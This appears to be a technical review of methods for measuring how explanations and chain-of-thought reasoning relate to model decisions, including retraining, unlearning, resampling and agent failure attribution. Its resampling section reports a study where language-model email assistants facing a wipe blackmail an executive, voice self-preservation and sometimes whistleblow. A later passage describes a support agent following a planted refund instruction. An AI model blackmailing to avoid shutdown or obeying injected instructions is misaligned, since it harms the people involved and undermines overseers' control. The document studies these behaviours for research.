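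Counterfactual Training makes text with missing words familiar to the model by doubling each training batch. It adds a copy of every example that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, with the rest hidden. Across six text-classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

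In ordinary models, replacing words with zeros could lower accuracy by about 10 points more than replacing the same words with a blank marker. After Counterfactual Training, the differences between ways of hiding words almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the training removed an artifact.

Explanations also scored lower on the trained models. In a fidelity test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanation method's score dropped from 72.8 to 47.8. Hase and colleagues argue that scores are higher without this training because unfamiliar text can easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. But some of the 25-point drop may have another cause. A model that often trains with most words missing may learn to use several clues instead of one, so removing any one clue does less harm.

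*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the retraining needed by fine-tuning an existing model once, on inputs with up to a fixed share of their elements removed at random. To keep the test inputs similar to these, the tester removes only a random sample of the elements that an explanation marks, and never more than the fixed share. If the limit is 10% of an image and the explanation marks 40%, the tester removes at most a quarter of the marked pixels.

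To compare this test with others, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into reasonable explanations, so that they knew the true order of quality. Noisier explanations should cause smaller falls in accuracy, so the ideal correlation between noise and measured fall is −1. The table gives results for two kinds of explanation, SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image.

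| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Limiting how much of the input was removed gave much of the improvement even without fine-tuning, but the hardest case needed fine-tuning too. On a set of film-review sentences, plain removal already achieved a perfect −1.00, so unfamiliar input does not always disturb a ranking.

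### Agents that practise in strange positions

Random play during training is the agent's counterpart of hiding random words. Witty and colleagues trained versions of their Amidar agent on games that opened with 30 or 50 random actions. The agent trained with 50 did better than the original in every condition. It earned almost twice as much reward both when it took over games from people and when it played on the altered boards. When one enemy started elsewhere on its path, the agent earned nearly as much reward as a benchmark agent trained only on such boards.

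Where the original agent had lost nine-tenths of its reward, a doubling would restore it to only a fifth of the normal level. Random openings reduced the artifact in Amidar, but an evaluator who tested the new agent could still attribute a good deal of the lost reward to the importance of the edited feature when the unfamiliar input had caused it.

The improvement on altered boards is surprising because no sequence of random moves could have produced them. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation. An agent that trains only on the states along its best route can learn accidental associations, such as one between a background colour and a move. Also training it on states where the same move is right but the colour differs makes it more likely to ignore colour, including colours it has never seen. This would help evaluators, who cannot train the agent on every possible edit.

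### Removing whole runs from the training data

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) removes recorded runs, or trajectories, from the data an agent learns from. The agents learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without playing themselves. The paper works with trajectories because, as *TREX* (2026) points out, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences rather than separate data points.

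Retraining once for every recording would take too long, so Deshmukh and colleagues use a sequence model to summarize each recording as a list of numbers and group recordings with similar summaries. They leave out one group at a time and train a new agent with the same settings and initial weights. To explain a decision, they find the groups whose absence changes the agent's action most, then choose the one whose removal changes the overall dataset least.

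This method can identify which experience taught an agent to act in a certain way, but not which step of a later run decided the outcome, because the researchers change nothing in that run.

The results also show that the effect of removing a group of recordings is hard to separate from the effect of retraining. In a small grid-world maze, leaving out a group changed the agent's action in 2 to 14% of cases. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the action changed in 90 to 94% of cases, whichever of the eight groups was left out. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two unrelated agents choosing evenly at random would disagree 94% of the time. Retraining alone probably changed most of the actions. A useful control would be to retrain without a random set of recordings of the same size.

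Two of the eight removals raised the agent's estimated reward, from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2, and those two groups received 57% of the attributions. In their reproducibility study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found only partial support for the claim that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated reward, and results from the game Q\*Bert contradicted it. They could not support the claim, which came from a study with ten participants, that people correctly recognize the responsible trajectories.

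In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) add that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. They attribute actions to shorter behavioural segments instead. Deshmukh and colleagues had partly done this by cutting the Seaquest recordings into 30-step pieces.

### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

If someone deletes a step from a model's written reasoning, the knowledge behind it remains in the model's weights, and the model may restore the deleted step. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore try to remove the step from the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025).

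They have a model write out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, split the reasoning into sentences, and train the model to unlearn one sentence at a time. Five rounds of training make that sentence's content words less likely, while a penalty keeps the model's output on reasoning steps from other questions close to what it was. They ask the model the question again, this time without letting it write out its reasoning. If unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful, meaning it matches how the model reached its answer.

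The altered model receives an ordinary question, so its input is familiar, but the training may have damaged the model. Tutek and colleagues checked for this with 20 other questions from each dataset, and the altered models kept about 95% or more of their answers. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer to between 22 and 71% of questions. Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed the answer to between 16 and 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, since a model may have several routes to an answer and unlearning may remove only one.

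Answers changed more often where the unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but heavier damage to the model would produce the same pattern. The checks on other questions make widespread damage unlikely, but they do not rule out damage confined to the question's topic. To test for that, researchers could unlearn an equally long but irrelevant sentence on the same topic and count how often the answer changes.

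The method also excludes some of the most interesting cases, which are the questions where writing out the reasoning changes the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies the same restriction when it uses the test.

The six approaches differ in what they remove or disturb, where they do it, and how often someone has to train.

| Approach | What it removes or disturbs | Where | Training needed |
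|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Pixels ranked as important | Every training and test image | New models for each ranking and each share removed |
| Counterfactual Training | Random words | A copy of each training example | Once |
| F-Fidelity | Random pixels, words or time steps, up to a limit | Inputs used for fine-tuning | Once, starting from an existing model |
| Random openings | The agent's first actions | Practice games | Once |
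| Trajectory removal | A group of recorded runs | The training data | A new agent for each group |
| Unlearning | The content of one sentence | The model's weights | A short run for each sentence |

### The retrained model is a different model

Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, object that ROAR evaluates the retrained model and not the one that made the original predictions. This matters in the 16-feature example because all 16 features share the noise term d·η, and a model fitted to all of them uses the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Those features contain nothing about the label, but the original model relies on them, and its accuracy collapses without them. The retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four features it has left. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the task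 doesn't require the 12 features, but it misses the original model's dependence on them, which the test without retraining correctly detects.

Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative. If a newly trained model does worse without certain inputs, those inputs were very likely useful to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the original model may not have used the inputs or the new model may have learned to use other inputs instead.

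Removed information often has substitutes elsewhere in the input. The 63.53% accuracy on images with nine-tenths of their pixels missing shows how much neighbouring pixels repeat one another. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing shares of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur when the last copy of some information disappears. This could also work for an agent that sees a fact in several places, such as a search result and its own notes. It works less well for written reasoning, because a capable model can often rederive a missing step from the question. Retraining would then show that the task doesn't require the step, but not whether the model used it in the run under study.

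Retraining an agent changes its policy, and therefore also the states it visits. A courier that has practised everywhere succeeds with probability 0.85 on the stairs and 0.80 in the right corridor, so it has a reason to replace the corridor with the stairs. Its normal success rate would rise only from 0.89 to 0.895, but it would regularly visit a place the original courier never entered. In a longer task, the step the evaluator wanted to study might no longer occur. Penalizing the agent during retraining for departing from its old choices in familiar states would limit this drift, much as Tutek and colleagues' penalty limits changes to unrelated text.

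Wei and colleagues favour adding edited examples to the training data from the start, so that nobody has to retrain for each test. This still produces a different model than ordinary training would. The most complete answer, from Hase and colleagues, is to use the specially trained model for the real task as well, so that the tested model and the working model are the same. That is reasonable when it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, but it can't explain a failure by a model already in use.

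### What the shape of a deletion gives away

The shape of a deleted region can also reveal the label. If an explanation marks all the pixels of a bird and the tester blanks them out, a bird-shaped hole remains. A model trained on thousands of such images can learn to identify the bird from the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, so the test wrongly gives a good explanation a poor score. Zheng and colleagues give this problem as a reason for fine-tuning on random deletions, whose shapes reveal nothing about the label.

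Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different problem, which can make a poor explanation look good. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that nobody can add information about a source by processing a signal without further access to that source. In this setting,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where X is the image, Z stands for the model and the explanation method, A is the map of pixel importance, Ã is the map after processing, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Blurring a map therefore cannot make it more informative about the model. If blurring improves the map's ROAR score, the score must be responding to something else.

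They prove that this can happen with a two-feature example. Each feature is a fair coin flip, and the label equals the first. An importance map points to one of the two features, depending on the model. If the map points to each equally often, ROAR deletes the first feature half the time, and the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If the map is then processed so that it always points to the first feature, it no longer reveals anything about the model. But ROAR rates the processed map as better, because it now deletes the first feature every time and accuracy drops to 50%.

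Song and colleagues then blurred real importance maps in two simple ways, on three image datasets. Accuracy after retraining fell, which counts as an improvement, in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 76 of 81 with the other, probably because deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained classifiers were right 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was deleted but only 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle, although neither deletion used any knowledge of the model.

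This casts some doubt on the methods that originally scored best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they delete. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score, rather than rejecting ROAR.

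They tested only images and caution that the bias may take other forms in text. Trajectories probably have some version of it, since neighbouring steps often overlap in content. Deleting ten consecutive steps may therefore remove more information than deleting ten scattered ones, regardless of how important the steps are. The fidelity test that Cheng and colleagues used always randomizes one unbroken stretch, so a random stretch of the same length would be a fairer baseline than scattered steps.

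### Who can afford to retrain

Hooker and colleagues built 540 edited datasets and trained five classifiers on each, or 2,700 in all. Applying the same procedure to every step of a single 100-step trajectory would take 500 training runs, which is infeasible for a frontier language model.

Unlearning takes far less computation per step, but Tutek and colleagues still had to limit themselves to 250 questions per dataset because of the computation required, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Training the agent once to handle removals is the most practical option, because later tests need no more training. It works best when the evaluator knows in advance what kinds of edit the tests will use. Random openings prepare a game-playing agent for odd positions, but a language agent may face deleted reasoning, altered search results or a history in another model's style. Practice with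 one of these may not carry over to the others.

All these methods also require access to the model's weights or its training. Outside evaluators of a closed model usually have neither, so they have to choose edits that keep the input similar to the data the model was trained on.

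## Resampling reasoning from the model's own policy

The model itself can supply familiar replacement text. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a model restarted from the same point usually writes something different, and each version is one it could have produced anyway. *Resampling* uses these versions as the comparison, so nobody has to write a replacement or retrain the model. The evaluator keeps the reasoning up to a certain sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and looks at how the runs end.

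Resampling the courier's route would compare the left corridor, with a success rate of 0.90, to the right corridor, with a success rate of 0.80. The courier never takes the stairs on its own initiative, so its trouble on them could not affect the result.

Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and colleagues made the main case for using this method on written reasoning in *Thought Branches*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026. The paper argues that a single chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's decision, because it is only one sample of what the model might have written for the same prompt. On this view, a sentence's effect is how it changes the distribution of outcomes, and a single edited run can't show that.

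### From forking words to anchoring sentences

The method began with single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had GPT-3.5 answer a question and recorded the alternatives it might have written at each position. They took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, put each in place of the original token, and collected 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is then an average over the alternatives w, weighted by their probability:

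o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w)

The 5% cut-off keeps the test on-policy. Bigelow and colleagues point out that many tokens would change the outcome if they were forced in. For example, a story would certainly go differently if Billy woke up in a "coconut" instead of a hotel, but the model would hardly ever write that.

One question asked for the name of an actress born on June 19, 1972. At first the model's most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once the model wrote "Mia", nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. In a word problem about electricity use, the final answer even depended on whether the model opened a bracket for an inessential remark. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle but in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

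With 30 continuations per alternative, some of these jumps may be due to chance. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) cites later work by Bigelow and others, which found that much of the apparent token-to-token movement is sampling noise.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, moved from tokens to whole sentences, which more often correspond to steps of reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences, and had the model write 100 continuations from each sentence.

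One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the resampled runs, expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Early answering misses this rise because the model has not yet done the conversion when it has to answer.

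The two tests also identify different kinds of sentence as important. Early answering gives the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gives them to planning and expressions of doubt, including those where the model backtracks. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks spans of reasoning and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Like early answering, it mostly identifies calculations, which are 11 times as common among its critical spans as elsewhere.

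Both rankings can be correct. An answer may depend on a calculation that the model was bound to do once it had chosen a plan. Masking the calculation removes something the answer needs, but when the model resamples that step, it usually does the same calculation again. Resampling therefore attributes the answer to the plan. This makes resampling more useful for finding where the run could have gone differently, and masking more useful for finding which numbers the answer relies on.

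Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model on the same ten problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found that many influential sentences in a 7-billion-parameter model were plans or self-reflection, but it identified them by the attention they received from later sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, that measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the resampling results, so the 2026 finding only loosely supports the pattern.

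### How redrawing gives a sentence its score

*Counterfactual importance*, the measure from *Thought Anchors*, works as follows for a sentence S:

1. Keep everything before S and have the model write 100 continuations. Each opens with a new sentence T in the place of S.
2. Convert S and each T into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Keep only the continuations where the similarity between S and T is below a cut-off.
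3. Record the distribution of final answers in the continuations that remain.
4. Record the same distribution for 100 continuations in which S stays in place. These runs also serve as the redraws for the next sentence, so they cost nothing extra.
5. Compare the two distributions.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the answers after a redraw and Q for the answers with S in place, it is

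D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

summed over the possible answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It has no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the sentence helped or did harm.

An invented example shows why the procedure discards redraws that repeat the original meaning.

| Continuations | Share that reach the right answer |
|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 80% |
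| 60 redraws with the same meaning | 80% |
| 40 redraws with a different meaning | 50% |

Across all 100 redraws, the share is 68%, and the divergence from the original 80% is only 0.04. Across just the 40 redraws that differ from the original sentence, the divergence is 0.22. The 60 near-copies dilute the result because they keep the sentence's content, so they can't show what would happen without it.

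### Ideas that return after removal

When resampling removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may express it again a few sentences later. Its answer then stays the same, and the idea looks unimportant. *Thought Branches* therefore measures an idea's *resilience*, the number of times the reasoning must be resampled before the idea stops reappearing. The procedure resamples the reasoning from the target sentence onward and finds the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, it resamples again from the new sentence. It counts the rounds until nothing similar appears or it reaches a set limit.

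The same search allows a stricter importance measure, which the paper calls *counterfactual++ importance*. It uses the same KL divergence but keeps only runs where the idea is absent from the redrawn sentence and everything after it.

The researchers applied these measures to a well-known test scenario in which a model works as an email assistant called Alex. It learns from the emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. They tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

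The models often wrote that their survival came first. These self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate of a model that blackmailed in around half of its runs. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation sentences were probably rationalizations and that the decision came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

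The figures for self-preservation are too small to treat as measurements, so it is safer to say that the study detected no effect. Two batches of 100 runs from the same fifty-fifty distribution differ by about 0.01 on average through chance alone. Averages well below that probably mean that in most comparisons, nearly all runs ended the same way, with or without the sentence.

The finding also covers only the model's written sentences, not its motives. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing a sentence about survival leaves that instruction in place, and the model may act on it without restating it in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* calls this a null finding and notes that the written text may not match the model's internal processing.

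The high score for planning has its own weakness, because it depends on selecting runs by what happened after the redraw. On the ordinary importance measure, all the categories of sentence scored about the same, and planning stood out only when the researchers kept just the runs where the idea never returned. Suppose a model blackmails in 80% of runs whether or not a given planning sentence is present, and always states a plan before it does so. Keeping only the runs without any such plan leaves just the 20% that never blackmail, so the measured rate falls from 80% to zero even though the sentence made no difference at that position. The model may have dropped the blackmail because it had no plan, or it may have written no plan because it had already turned to something else. This problem affects the null result for self-preservation less, since a model can easily blackmail someone without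 mentioning its survival.

### The model's own sentences against borrowed ones

*Thought Branches* also compares resampling directly with the kind of edit that Lanham and colleagues introduced. The researchers tried to talk models out of blackmail, or out of reporting someone's misconduct, by inserting a sentence into the reasoning. The sentence expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered the consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. It came from one of four sources:

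- a person wrote it;
- it came from another model's reasoning;
- it came from the same model's reasoning in a different run;
- the model produced it at that very point, and the researchers picked it from a batch of redraws because it had the desired meaning.

Handwritten and transplanted sentences had effects on the final outcome that clustered around zero, while sentences resampled in context reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. The researchers chose the five most important positions in each chain, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

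The model's immediate reaction to the inserted sentence differed far less. The researchers classified the text around each insertion by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table omits the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan shift |
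|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in context | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan in 67.4% of cases, and the other sentences did so in 62.0 to 64.7%. This gap is too small to explain the large difference in outcomes. Part of the explanation may be that a shifted plan isn't always a better one. In one example, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach followed the model's reasoning about the passcode needed for the wipe. The model reconsidered and turned to exploiting the executive's affair. Models may also have changed course for a few sentences and then returned to blackmail, which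 a window of 128 characters on each side would miss.

In the mathematics task, the models ignored resampled sentences more often than any other kind, and handwritten sentences shifted the plan most often. In the other two tasks, the models ignored resampled sentences least often, so results from one task may not generalize to another. The researchers suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

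### Do edits understate causes, or do models rightly ignore them?

*Thought Branches* takes the comparison as evidence that artificial edits understate the causal influence of reasoning. An alternative explanation is that the measured effect of the edits was accurate, and the model was right to disregard a stray remark.

The distribution of a language model's continuations depends only on the text in front of it. If a person inserted exactly the sentence that the model would have drawn, the distribution would be the same. So if handwritten and resampled sentences lead to different distributions of continuations, the difference must come from their wording.

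Many of the borrowed sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence instead responded to its context. After the model had speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode, it wrote that this was speculative. A specific objection gives the model a reason to drop the idea, which a general expression of doubt does not. The comparison therefore confounds how familiar a sentence is with how good an objection it makes.

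In slides on *Thought Branches*, the researchers suggest that models discard foreign text because it seems "not me" or "not relevant". The evidence favours relevance. Sentences from the same model's other runs have the right style, yet their effect faded like that of other inserted text. In Li and Goyal's recovery test, distracting text from the same model also had practically the same effect as text from another model. *Thought Branches* also tested sentences that an AI agent made more probable by using the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. A cleaner test would insert pairs of sentences that make the same specific objection, one probable in context and one improbable.

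Models trained to reason are also fairly good at spotting bad steps, which supports the view that they are right to ignore some edits. Von Recum and colleagues tested how often models could locate the first mistake in a flawed solution. In multi-step arithmetic, QwQ-32B found it 90.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4, which was not trained to reason at length. But *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models recognize unhelpful thoughts when asked about them but struggle to recover when those thoughts appear in their own reasoning. Larger models were often more easily distracted by short irrelevant passages. We therefore can't assume that a model ignores an edit only when it should.

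Sometimes an edit has little effect simply because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) had two small Qwen models reason about whether to move a file, then reversed the words that stated whether the file was locked. In runs where the file was locked, this edit changed the probability of the move command by 28% as much as swapping the entire reasoning did in one model, and 23% as much in the other. It never led either model to move a locked file. The models could still follow the conclusions they had already drawn from the original statement.

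### Foreign text that does change the outcome

Other experiments show that inserted text can have a substantial effect. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item, such as Einstein, that appeared in more than 99% of ordinary answers. They then inserted a decision to leave that item out at the start of the model's reasoning. The reason given was either "plausible", such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups, or "extreme", a hatred of humans written partly in capital letters.

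| Model | Item included, no insertion | With plausible reason | With extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The models would almost never write the extreme sentence themselves, yet in two of the three models it suppressed the item more than the plausible sentence did. The inserted text was a firm decision placed at the start, before any reasoning that might contradict it, and the model lost nothing by following it. The *Thought Branches* insertions were mild remarks in the middle of a developed argument. These differences probably matter more than how familiar the text was.

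Editing a model's reasoning text can also change physical actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot-control model had a lower success rate when its instruction named the wrong object. Replacing its reasoning with the reasoning for the right object recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss. Corrupting the reasoning when the instruction was correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

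Informal experiments that other researchers posted on a web forum are the closest challenge to *Thought Branches*, because they include a blackmail scenario and a form of resampling. The researchers tried to steer three models in five settings. The simplest method, inserting prepared text at random positions about every tenth of the way through the reasoning, generally worked best. Resampling did not work in any of the five settings. According to the researchers, a model already heading towards a behaviour just expressed it in different words.

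The two studies used resampling differently, though. In the forum experiments, the program looked for certain words, such as "leverage" in the blackmail scenario, and redrew the text until they were gone, up to ten times. The model could easily express the same plan in other words. *Thought Branches* instead selected redraws that expressed a new thought, such as an ethical concern. The forum result therefore doesn't show that resampled sentences have little effect. It does show that inserted text can have a strong effect when it is direct and repeated. In one case, a model twice reasoned its way back to refusing a harmful request and gave in only after the second edit.

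None of these results makes handwritten edits a good measure of a natural sentence's importance. Hao and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning can control its answer, but they did not measure what any sentence in its ordinary reasoning about scientists contributes, and that contribution can't be inferred from the size of their effect. A handwritten edit with a weak effect also doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence on the answer. Resampling is better suited to the narrower question of what a sentence did in an actual run, because it compares the sentence with others the model might have written in its place.

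### Sentences the model almost never varies

Resampling can test a sentence only if the model sometimes writes something different in its place. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans and expressions of doubt often changed when resampled, while calculations and restatements of the problem mostly stayed the same. They warn that a sentence's importance score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten resamples differ in meaning. If a sentence's meaning changes in 2% of resamples, an evaluator needs about 500 resamples to get ten that differ.

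When an idea is very resilient, counterfactual++ importance relies on unusual runs, because runs without the idea are rare in the model's normal behaviour. Each resample comes from the model's own policy, but repeatedly selecting for the idea's absence can lead to reasoning that the model seldom produces. With a strict enough threshold, such a run would count as off-policy. If the idea appears in every continuation, the method cannot estimate its importance.

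The results also depend on the embedding model used to judge whether two sentences differ. Both papers set the cut-off at the median similarity in their data, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*, so about half of all redraws count as different regardless of how many really are. A sentence and its negation can also score as similar because they share most of their words. An evaluator could check for these problems by having people label a sample of pairs, or by repeating the analysis with a second embedding model and a different cut-off.

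### What the method costs

Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, costing roughly two dollars, for each answer they analysed. Resampling longer reasoning is far more expensive. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Running 100 continuations from every sentence of one such solution takes 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each is half the length of the original. *Thought Branches* lists the amount of computation required as the method's main limitation and describes the method as better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

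Bulut found that limiting the length of the continuations, which evaluators may do to save money, can create false turning points. Bulut cut off two small models' reasoning at various points on 89 mathematics problems and allowed 1,024 more tokens of reasoning each time. The success rate often jumped at some point, as if the model had just completed a crucial step, but in many cases the remaining work had merely become short enough to fit the limit. One model solved none of the harder problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% of them with 8,192.

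Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model passed the test for reasoning whose value a fresh start could not match. Continuing still beat starting again in all nine cases where the token budgets matched exactly, but mostly because it reached the same answers with fewer tokens. Differences in token budget matter more for claims about whole stretches of reasoning than for comparisons of neighbouring sentences, where the remaining budget hardly changes.

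*Thought Branches* includes a design that takes less compute, for evaluators interested in a type of sentence rather than one particular run. Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidate. For each version of a résumé, the researchers generated 500 chains of thought but resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions after each group. Because the decision had only two outcomes, they could report the direction of the effect as well as its size. For one résumé, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model 7.5 percentage points more likely to say yes. For another, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual made it 5.9 points less likely to do so.

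Access can be a bigger obstacle than cost, because an evaluator must be able to see the model's reasoning and restart it from the middle. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't see their thinking tokens. For the same reason, only the developers of those models can resample their reasoning sentence by sentence.

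## Replaying whole agent runs to find the step that caused a failure

Evaluators can intervene on a tool-using agent between steps, which is coarser than intervening on individual sentences of its reasoning. Each tool call ends a step, and an evaluator can send the messages recorded up to that point back to the model and let it continue from there, even if the model's developer hides its reasoning. Evaluators usually do this because an agent has failed and its developer wants to know which step to fix.

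*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs at the third step, which only carries out the decision made at the second.

### Failure attribution and the Who&When benchmark

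Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built the Who&When benchmark for it. They call a step a *decisive error* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

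The benchmark has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent language-model systems, mostly on questions that need web searches or files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures from the logs, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The definition is counterfactual, but the labels rest on the experts' judgement of what a correction would have done.

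The best method in the original paper named the right step 14.2% of the time, a figure that later papers quote. This is GPT-4o's average over short and long runs, with and without access to the correct answer. Picking a step at random scores 11.6% when averaged the same way. Recent models do much better. The table combines the original results with those from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

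| Method | Right step, short runs (about 9 steps) | Right step, long runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, given the correct answer (2025) | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| ReCast, a detector trained on labelled runs | 45.4% | 33.3% |

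The ranking among recent models means little. Their scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set has 28 runs and that the best and worst models differ by only four. ReCast's scores come from a larger set.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ask how well a rule could find the failing step without reading the run. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on short runs, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time on long ones. Recent models clearly beat both rules, so they must use some information from the logs.

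A failed run may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers by changing a database. They replayed each failed run and looked for the first change after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the right final database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, and the benchmark's convention was to label the point where the agent gave up.

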